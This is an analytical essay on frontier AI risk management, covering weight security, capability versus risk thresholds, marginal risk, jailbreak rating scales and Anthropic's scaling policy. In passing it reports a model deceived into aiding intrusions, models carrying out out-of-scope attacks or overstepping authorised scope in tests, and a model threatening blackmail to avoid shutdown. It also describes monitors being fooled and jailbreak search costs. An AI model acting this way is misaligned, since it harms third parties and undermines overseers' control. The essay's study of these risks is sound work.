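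This makes a stronger case for early security than for early deployment safeguards. If a developer releases a model with weak classifiers and then finds that it is more dangerous than the tests showed, it can tighten them the same week. If it stored the weights badly, though, someone may already have stolen them by the time it improves the storage. The most demanding security measures take years to build, so a developer that starts on them only after a model crosses a threshold will not finish in time. It has to plan its security for the models it expects to have when the work is complete.

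### Easier targets

Some attackers will respond to better protection by going elsewhere. Schneier (2005), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures*, discusses a newspaper column that distinguishes measures that reduce a threat from those that only shift it. The column's example of a measure that reduces the threat is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that leads the police to a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so it makes stealing any car riskier. A visible steering lock may only lead the thief to take another car.

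Most of what an AI developer does to protect its weights is closer to a steering lock, which tends to send thieves to other cars. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and only one adopts strict security. A thief who wants any such model will attack the other company, so the first company's spending hardly makes the public safer. A developer therefore has a reason to be only the second-easiest target, which costs much less than being a hard one. Thieves can also choose among copies of a single model. If a developer guards its own data centre well but a customer keeps the weights on a badly protected server, the thief will go to the customer. Society therefore gains most when everyone who holds models of similar capability has to meet the same minimum security standard.

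Schechter and Smith suggest that companies can also protect one another by sharing what they learn when they are attacked. The thief's next attempt is then less likely to succeed, and companies known to share become less attractive targets. AI developers could likewise share what they learn from jailbreaks and attempted intrusions.

Displacement of attackers to easier targets matters least for the leading model. A thief who wants a capability that only this model has cannot get it from a rival, although an attacker who needs less may manage with a freely available model. Attackers therefore still have a reason to target the leading company even when every other developer is easier to attack, which supports requiring stricter safeguards of it than of companies several steps behind.

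### Attempts so far

The public record of attacks on AI developers is short and probably misleading. In 2024 RAND knew of at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak is evidence of a break-in by a foreign intelligence service. But many of RAND's national security interviewees said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of known thefts by states is weak reassurance.

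In a more recent case, attackers used a model without stealing it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was testing defences for a security company. So at least one capable attacker found it easier to deceive the model than to take its weights. Because attackers can choose the easiest route, SL4 security would not have stopped this operation, but better monitoring of users would have.

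AI companies say that copying through outputs has happened on a larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account is not neutral evidence. If the account is right, it is a clear example of attackers seeking out more capable models.

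The three developers were apparently after commercially useful skills such as coding, which fits the earlier point that a model can attract attackers without being dangerous. Anthropic had dropped protection against distillation from its ASL-2 security standard in October 2024, because the models under that standard had not reached the thresholds for potentially harmful capabilities. This was consistent with making safeguards proportional to harm. But a copy trained on a model's outputs lacks the original developer's classifiers, so for models above the thresholds, distillation has to count as a form of theft.

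## Whether capability is a good proxy for risk

In the argument from expected harm, dangerous capability alone determines H, the harm a model would add in a year without safeguards. Critics object that two equally capable models can have very different values of H, so a rule based only on capability will set safeguards that are too strict for one or too lax for the other.

### What else the harm depends on

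Suppose the $1,000 million for the invented model C comes from 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a year, each with a 1% chance of success and an average harm of $100 million per success. The number of attempts depends on how many people with access to the model want to do harm. The chance of success depends partly on the model and partly on how hard the remaining steps are, such as obtaining a pathogen. The harm per success depends on how well the victims defend themselves and recover. Each row after the first changes one of these inputs and keeps the model's capability the same.

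| Invented figures | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success, $ million | H, $ million a year | Safeguards with the smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C as before | 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 | Strict |
| Only vetted customers have access | 20 | 1% | 100 | 20 | None |
| Fewer people intend harm | 300 | 1% | 100 | 300 | Standard |
| The remaining steps are harder | 1,000 | 0.2% | 100 | 200 | Standard |
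| Victims are better defended | 1,000 | 1% | 50 | 500 | Standard |

Access is a special case because the developer chooses it. If vetting has already cut H to $20 million, the developer cannot count vetting again as a safeguard, so "none" in that row means no safeguards beyond vetting. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, and only Fable 5 went on general release. Amodei gives a related example in a public reply to a critic, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints on his blog, thezvi. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners, for defensive work, until it had stronger cyber safeguards in June.

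The table leaves out harm that a model does without anyone asking for it. Such harm depends on the model's propensity to cause it as well as its capability.

### Risk thresholds

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare two ways of deciding when a model is too dangerous. A capability threshold leaves the resulting risk implicit, while a risk threshold limits it directly. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

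Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates improved.

In the invented example, too, the cut-off of $667 million of harm came first, and a capability threshold followed from it. To derive that threshold, a developer has to make assumptions about access, intentions and defences, and those assumptions can go out of date. If the number of attempts doubled, a model with an H of $400 million would have an H of $800 million and need strict safeguards, even though the model and its test scores had not changed.

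Established safety practice also starts from harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, rely on an international guide for safety standards that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. They warn that emerging practices at AI companies may not fit established risk management and may even undermine it.

Ziosi and colleagues also point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, the tools connected to it and the software around it, so capability is not quite a fixed property of the model. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A developer needs such a list before it can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Ziosi and colleagues do not propose solutions to these problems.

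Many capability thresholds already contain assumptions about risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. A model meets Amazon's threshold if it would let someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking find and exploit valuable new flaws, beyond what public tools allow. One of the coding company Magic's criteria is a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker spends to find such flaws. Google's threshold is enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is close to a risk threshold, because applying it requires estimating how many attackers there are and how much damage they would do. Meta starts with outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and works back to the abilities that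 would make them possible.

Jackson and colleagues still find that many thresholds rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence from real attacks.

### Protection outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more radical objection in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model cannot see. A phishing email may be an ordinary message whose harm comes from the attachment or web page that goes with it. A model that refused to write any email a fraudster might use would be useless for business. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for instance in email filters and browsers.

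*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. It argues that policy should focus on resilience, so that society can absorb harm.

The critics are right that capability is a poor proxy for risk in phishing. Almost any recent model can write a convincing email, so losses depend far more on filters, banks and how quickly victims notice than on small differences in capability. The argument is weaker for biological weapons. One can infer a good deal about the purpose of a request for help in making a pathogen more transmissible, and few defences comparable to an email filter protect people from a working pathogen. Cyberattacks fall between the two, because companies can repair their software but may not do so before an attacker finds the flaw.

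Better outside defences also may not remove the reason for treating models differently. If they halved the harm from every model, strict safeguards would be worthwhile only for models that would have caused at least about $1,333 million of harm under the old defences, instead of $667 million. More capable models would still need stricter safeguards, but the strict level would start at a higher capability. Strictness could stay the same as capability rises only if the defences improved as fast as the models did.

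### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on the gap between what a model knows and what a person can do with it. In this randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, 153 novices tried laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet.

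On the main measure, completing the workflow, four people (5.2%) in the group with language models succeeded, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without. The models at the time did well on written biology tests, so anyone judging the danger by those tests would have expected a larger effect. Much of the difficulty was probably in the manual work, which is hard to learn from a chatbot.

The result is very uncertain because so few participants succeeded. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% range of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates, so the trial does not rule out that the models nearly tripled the rate. The group with language models also did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong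 and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold or tenfold uplift from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a modest one.

The laboratory trial is no evidence about later models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with the models of 2026. Anthropic ran two uplift trials with Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei writes that the company has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons, but he gives no figures.

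Anthropic first released models with classifiers against such weapons in May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That was about a month before the trial began. In hindsight, the classifiers may have guarded against a risk that was still small. But Anthropic's rule treated uncertainty about a model's risk as a reason for stricter safeguards, and in May the company did not yet have the trial's results.

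Laboratory success is in turn an imperfect guide to the likelihood of an outbreak, as the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the trial suggested.

### What a model tends to do

Models with similar abilities can also behave differently. In September 2026 Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at Critical for cyberattacks. Its framework had no higher capability threshold to separate the two models, but the behavioural tests did. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been more capable, which would give it more ways to exceed its instructions.

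The same problem affects a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Next Web reported it in September in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In a simulation, the institute gave a pre-release version of Astra tasks with defined targets and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the permitted scope through the targets' software suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

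Completing an attack takes both a decision to attempt it and the skill to finish it, so Astra's higher rate of completed attacks does not show that it was almost five times as inclined to break the rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that Sol finishes 20% of the attacks it starts and Astra 90%. Then Sol started an attack in about 31.5% of its runs and Astra in about 32.4%, and skill explains nearly all of the gap. If instead both models finish 90% of the attacks they start, Sol started one in 7% of its runs and Astra in 32.4%, and inclination explains the whole gap. To separate the two, an evaluator needs to know how often each model tried and failed. It would also help to know whether Sol noticed that an attack was possible, because failing to notice could also explain a low rate of attempts.

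When choosing safeguards, the cause matters less than the rate, because a completed attack does the same damage either way. The cause matters more for predicting how the next model will behave. If skill explains the gap, a more skilled successor with the same inclinations will complete more attacks, and its developer should expect to need stricter safeguards.

In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic called the model by a wide margin the best-aligned it had released, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the guide for harder climbs. In an invented example, a model that oversteps half as often as its predecessor but succeeds five times as often when it does causes two and a half times as much harm. In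 a separate risk update, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

So propensity matters, but it is harder to measure than capability. Testers can establish that a model is able to do something by seeing it do so reliably under good conditions. To estimate how often it would do so unprompted, they need to know what situations it will meet in use and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

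Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 the AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming, or covert misbehaviour, because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional user's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down. The model threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had set out to make the model commit blackmail and had closed off its other options, so the result shows that the behaviour is possible but gives little evidence of how common it would be.

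### The same microbe at different levels

Anthropic borrowed its original levels from biosafety, where containment depends on more than how dangerous a microbe is. American laboratories follow *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2020), a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. Experts sort microbes into risk groups by how dangerous they are to people, but when a laboratory chooses a biosafety level, it also considers the procedure, the quantity, the chance of creating an aerosol and the skill of its staff.

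Under the manual, for example, staff can work with tuberculosis patients' samples at level 2 if the procedure does not create an aerosol, but they need level 3 to grow and handle cultures of the bacterium, even though its hazard class is the same in both cases. In 2020 the fourth edition of the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* went further and replaced the fixed levels with basic requirements, plus extra measures that depend on a risk assessment.

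On this precedent, an AI company should assess a model's planned use along with its capability. A model that finds software flaws may need less protection in one locked-down laboratory than in a public chat window.

But the biosafety precedent depends on knowing what the work will be. A laboratory director decides which procedures the staff may carry out, while a developer that releases a model to millions of people does not know what they will do with it. General release is more like mailing cultures of a bacterium to anyone who asks. The sender does not know which procedures the recipients will carry out, so the bacterium's hazard class is the most useful information the sender has. Capability should therefore be a better proxy for risk when a developer releases a model widely than when it uses the model internally for known tasks.

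### Why proponents still start with capability

Proponents of capability thresholds generally accept that risk depends on more than capability, but they argue that capability is still the best place to start, for three reasons.

A model's lack of capability is enough to rule out a harm. If a model cannot give anyone useful help with a biological weapon, it does not matter who has access to it, what they intend or how well society defends itself. The other components of risk lack this advantage, because a developer can seldom be sure that no user is malicious.

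A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities only if the tests drew out the model's full ability, and this argument is less and less available for the best models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the work behind Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The developer of such a model needs other arguments, about how it tends to behave and how it is controlled.

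Second, a developer can measure capability before anyone is hurt. The number of attacks and the damage they do become known only after release, and for rare disasters not even then, since many years can pass without one. But people can test other components of risk in advance too. Hong and colleagues tested the remaining steps in biology with harmless materials.

METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's defences in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if Anthropic had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

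Proponents also argue that capability limits how much harm misuse can do, which matters when a developer is unsure about everything else. In the invented example, strict safeguards cost $150 million a year, so that is the most a developer can waste by protecting a harmless model too strictly. If H turns out to be $3,000 million, the total is $630 million with standard safeguards and $210 million with strict ones, and the $420 million difference grows with H. A developer that cannot estimate the number of attackers should therefore give more weight to the harm that the model's capability makes possible.

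This last argument is the strongest, but the drawbacks of overprotection grow as a model becomes more useful. The argument justifies caution under uncertainty, but not ignoring good evidence that a harm is unlikely.

### Letting capability trigger an assessment

These arguments suggest that a rise in capability should oblige the developer to assess the risk, and that the assessment should determine the safeguards. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. According to *Section 2* of hugobowne's unofficial notes on the Mythos Preview system card, the company now gives less weight to whether a model is above or below a threshold and more to its overall assessment of the risk. If a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic has to discuss how it affects the company's latest Risk Report. Under the rules, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company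 publishes these reports every three to six months, covering the threats it considers, its evidence, its mitigations and its analysis of the risk.

The assessment needs a way to combine capability with the other factors that affect risk. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. They illustrate the method with phishing, where the inputs include how well AI writes and personalises messages, how it changes the volume of attacks and what countermeasures exist.

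A much simpler network with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose a model can write convincing personal messages in bulk. There is a 60% chance that criminals will adopt it widely and a 70% chance that email filters will keep up. If criminals adopt it, the chance that yearly losses rise by more than $1 billion is 10% if the filters keep up and 50% if they do not. If criminals do not adopt it, the chance is 2%. The overall probability is

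0.6 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.14

If police reports then confirm that criminals have adopted the model, the probability of adoption rises from 0.6 to 1, and the probability that losses rise by more than $1 billion increases to 22%. A regulator with a risk threshold of 20% would now require stricter safeguards, although the model had not changed. The same calculation can also estimate causes from outcomes. If losses do rise by more than $1 billion, the probability that the filters failed to keep up rises from 30% to 66%, so the developer can infer that weak filters are a likely part of the cause.

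Jackson and colleagues present this method as a way to combine different kinds of evidence, make the uncertainty explicit and update the estimate as new information arrives. Its users still have to supply the probabilities. Past crimes provide plenty of data for phishing, but most of the probabilities for an engineered epidemic would be expert guesses, and multiplying several guesses can make the result look more exact than it is. The main benefit in that case is that critics can see which guess they disagree with.

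### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering evidence up to 15 July. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) compares the report's ratings with those of February. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a misaligned model does serious damage in a high-stakes setting. Its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, but remained no higher than "low". Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence.

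These changes bear on whether capability is a good proxy for risk, because only one was directly about capability. In the system card for a later model, Anthropic attributed its "increased uncertainty" about alignment to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The biological assessment changed because the company found a gap in its safeguards. According to The Next Web, its blocking classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The change directly about capability was the weaker confidence about automated research, and the problem there was measurement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

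The gap in the classifiers is weaker evidence against the proxy than it seems, because proponents use capability to estimate H, while a failed safeguard raises r. A company that learned of the gap would need to repair it however capable its models were. The change in the alignment rating is better evidence because it was based on what models had done.

Anthropic divides misalignment risk into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause and the fraction of that harm its mitigations would miss. This is the earlier H × r formula with H split in two. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition but not obviously useful, because nobody knows how to measure the parts. He also objects that Anthropic argues from a list of eight pathways to catastrophe it had already thought of, which provides little evidence about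 pathways it had not considered.

Anthropic's risk assessment was meant to improve on capability tests, but much of its argument still depends on a claim about capability. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which would let them work against the company's oversight without leaving signs of it. It concedes that many of its other claims fail if this one is wrong.

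Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice the signs. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

METR has criticised Anthropic's method more than its conclusions. In its first review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company on that report's evidence alone, but that other evidence led it to accept that the risk was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* faulted Anthropic's staff survey and objected that the argument did not cover AI that speeds up research without fully automating it. According to Mowshowitz, METR again questioned the method in the autumn while affirming that the risk was low.

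Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for automated research. METR's estimates of the speed-up in progress ranged from about 1.3 to 3, and the threshold is 2. So an outside reviewer could think that the capability threshold had been passed but that the risk was low. An if-then commitment would have required the stricter safeguards even if the risk was low. Under a risk assessment, a developer can argue that they are not yet needed, and sometimes it will be right.

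The difficulty is that the developer itself decides when it is right. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report but did not do so in August. METR's access did not fully solve the problem either. McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, admits that Anthropic "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He defends the redactions by saying the details could help competitors go faster.

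Assessments are also slow. According to Bowman, assessing the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 took six months and required information from hundreds of people. Developers now release major models more often than every six months, so they cannot wait for a full assessment each time. METR finds regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of single models at release. Regular assessments would spread out the work but could leave a new model unassessed for months.

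A sensible compromise would be to apply stricter safeguards as soon as a model crosses a capability threshold. The developer should be able to relax them only after an assessment, checked by outsiders, shows that limited access, difficult remaining steps or good outside defences make the harm unlikely. Signs of misbehaviour, wider access and the failure of a safeguard should also require a new assessment, since a model's propensity to misbehave can change while its capability stays the same, as may have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

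## Whether protection should depend on what other models already offer

If criminals can already get the same help from a model that anyone can download, a new model of equal ability adds almost no danger, and strict safeguards on it prevent almost no harm. Some critics therefore want developers to base safeguards on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow for marginal risk in their policies, and in November 2026 an industry body drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that starts from marginal risk.

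### The choice of baseline

A developer can compare its model with a world without AI, with the tools and older models people already have, with its own previous model, or with a competitor's. Suppose misuse of all kinds would cause $3 billion of harm a year if model C went on sale without safeguards. The amount of that harm added by model C depends on which comparison the developer uses.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Harm in the baseline | Harm that model C adds | Safeguards with the smallest total |
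|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2,000 | 1,000 | Strict |
| Existing tools and the AI models of 2023 | 2,200 | 800 | Strict |
| The developer's previous model | 2,500 | 500 | Standard |
| A competitor's equally capable model, without safeguards | 2,980 | 20 | None |

Model C is the same in every row, but the recommended safeguards range from strict to none. All four figures can be correct, because the right comparison depends on the question. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has brought should compare with a world without AI. A developer that wants to know what its safeguards will achieve has to compare with a world where it has no safeguards but its competitors' models still exist.

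The developer's previous model is a poor baseline for deciding how much protection a new model needs, because the developer could withdraw the old model or protect it better. A fixed baseline, such as the 2023 models that Anthropic uses for comparison when assessing the risk of new biological weapons, reflects the present less accurately, but it doesn't change when a careless competitor releases a poorly protected model.

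### Whether attackers switch

When one model refuses a request, an attacker can try the next best model. If that model is equally capable and has no working safeguards, the refusal only briefly delays the attacker. According to this argument, a safeguard prevents harm only while no equivalent unprotected model is available.

Some commercial models are nearly unprotected. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI concluded that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of publicly documented jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search cost more than $14,200 on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol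 and found none.

As with theft, Grok's weak safeguards undercut Fable's only for tasks that Grok can do as well.

Even when an equivalent model exists, not everyone will switch to it, because running an open-weight model takes suitable hardware and some skill, and some people give up after a refusal. Suppose an open-weight model as capable as model C would make 70% of model C's $1,000 million of harm possible anyway. Model C's safeguards can then affect only the other $300 million, and standard safeguards have the smallest total cost. Strict safeguards remain the best choice only if the open model accounts for less than about a third of the harm, and having no safeguards is best only if it accounts for more than about 96%. A freely available equivalent is therefore a good reason to relax strict safeguards, but seldom a reason to remove safeguards entirely.

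There is little evidence on how many attackers switch to another model. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 took the trouble to deceive Claude, although it could have downloaded an open-weight model. But Claude may have been better at the work, in which case the group had no equivalent to switch to.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. If these estimates hold for dangerous capabilities, a developer's strictest safeguards are fully effective for less than a year.

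For model C, strict safeguards avert $180 million more harm a year than standard ones, or $60 million over a four-month lead. If the developer has to pay the extra $120 million for strict safeguards at the start, they are not worth it for a four-month lead, and the developer would break even only at eight months. If the extra cost builds up evenly over the year, four months would cost $40 million, and strict safeguards are worth having for as long as the lead lasts.

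Real safeguards have both upfront and running costs. A developer pays in advance to train a classifier or rebuild a data centre's security, but computing and wrongly refused requests cost money only while the safeguards are running. With a four-month lead, strict safeguards on model C break even when a quarter of the $120 million is due at the start.

Upfront spending may also protect later models. If the developer releases a better model every four months and can reuse its classifiers, it spreads the $120 million over three models a year, at $40 million each. A short lead is therefore a weak argument against strict safeguards at a company that keeps renewing its lead, but a better one at a company that catches up with the frontier just before open-weight models do.

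The delay before open-weight models catch up is also uncertain. An average across many tests can hide a long delay on one dangerous task, and developers of open-weight models can train them to do well on public tests. Release dates may understate the delay, since Anthropic had Mythos-class models for months before it offered one to the public. Companies that publish weights could also stop doing so. A developer would do better to wait until an equivalent open-weight model appears and test it than to relax its safeguards based on a forecast.

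A lead also gives society time to prepare, which the calculation for model C leaves out. Suppose strict safeguards hold for four months before an unprotected equivalent appears, averting about $327 million of harm compared with no safeguards. If companies use those months to repair their systems, and this halves the harm from the new model, they avert another $333 million over the rest of the year, roughly doubling the benefit of the lead. This extra benefit depends on defenders getting access to the model, or to what it finds, before attackers do.

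### Rating jailbreaks against a moving baseline

The Jailbreak Rating Framework is a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the Forum wants to give developers and security researchers a common way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

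Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four ratings, each from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing models and tools. A 3 means that the model's ability is about what it would be without safeguards.
- Capability scope is how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for.
- Ease of deployment is how little skill and human effort an attack then takes.
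- Ease of discovery runs from techniques that need heavy spending or privileged access to those that anyone can look up.

Capability gain matters most and limits the effect of the other three factors. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic adds little, because criminals already sell that service. It would rate higher if the model could do it better than those criminals.

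The baseline moves as models improve, so a jailbreak that scores a 2 today might score a 0 in 2028 for the same output. The Forum stresses that a 0 does not mean the jailbreak is harmless. Developers should still handle it through their ordinary policies. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

In July, Anthropic had published a similar draft, after Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Amazon researchers had allegedly bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The US government responded with export controls because it considered such abilities a threat to national security in the wrong hands. Anthropic hopes a shared scale will help developers and governments discuss such cases in consistent terms.

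Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks has five levels, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would add no capability now, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

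Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Fable 5's classifiers, which are meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Anthropic wants to allow the model to find other flaws, since finding and fixing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers. The classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic considers low-risk, as a safety margin.

A moving baseline is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because engineers' time is limited. It is riskier as a measure of how safe a model is. If the baseline includes competitors' models that are easy to jailbreak, one developer's weak safeguards lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks in every other developer's models. A developer could then report fewer serious jailbreaks each year without improving its safeguards.

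### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

Anthropic's 2023 policy took no account of competitors except in an extreme emergency. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that it had expected its capability thresholds to prompt governments and other developers to act. When a model crossed a threshold, the company would apply the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade the others. It already suspected that it could not defend its most capable models against states without their help.

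The plan partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic developed its classifiers partly to meet its own rule. But the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models came out before the trials finished. Governments also moved slowly. The ASL-3 safeguards had been manageable, but Anthropic thought that those for later levels might be impossible for one company, citing RAND's finding that no company could yet reach SL5.

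The company considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

Anthropic's current policy is based on the view that the risk to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, it loses influence and the ability to do safety research, and the world may end up less safe. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted but nobody gains by acting alone. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

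The argument depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other developers more careful or only faster. Competitors copied its policy, which supports the company's view. But competing with Anthropic also gives them a reason to hurry, and Anthropic profits from the conclusion that it should keep going. The argument is also much stronger against long pauses than against short ones. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for competitors to do the same, which its policy allows.

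### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has made three commitments that depend on what competitors do. It has promised to delay if it has a clear lead past the automated-research threshold. If all competitors with models past that threshold can make a strong argument that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but will not necessarily delay.

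The policy also has rules for arguing from marginal risk. If Anthropic judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry and continues partly because its own share is small, it must explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how the comparison affected its decision;
- what the benefits of continuing are;
- what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation.

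If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

These rules give the company a reason to avoid the word "high", because it does not have to give the four explanations if its report describes the industry's risk as moderate.

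*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that earlier versions of the policy also took competitors into account. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went further and allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government. Whereas those versions started from strong safeguards and allowed exceptions because of competitors, the new one starts from weaker safeguards that can become stronger depending on what competitors do.

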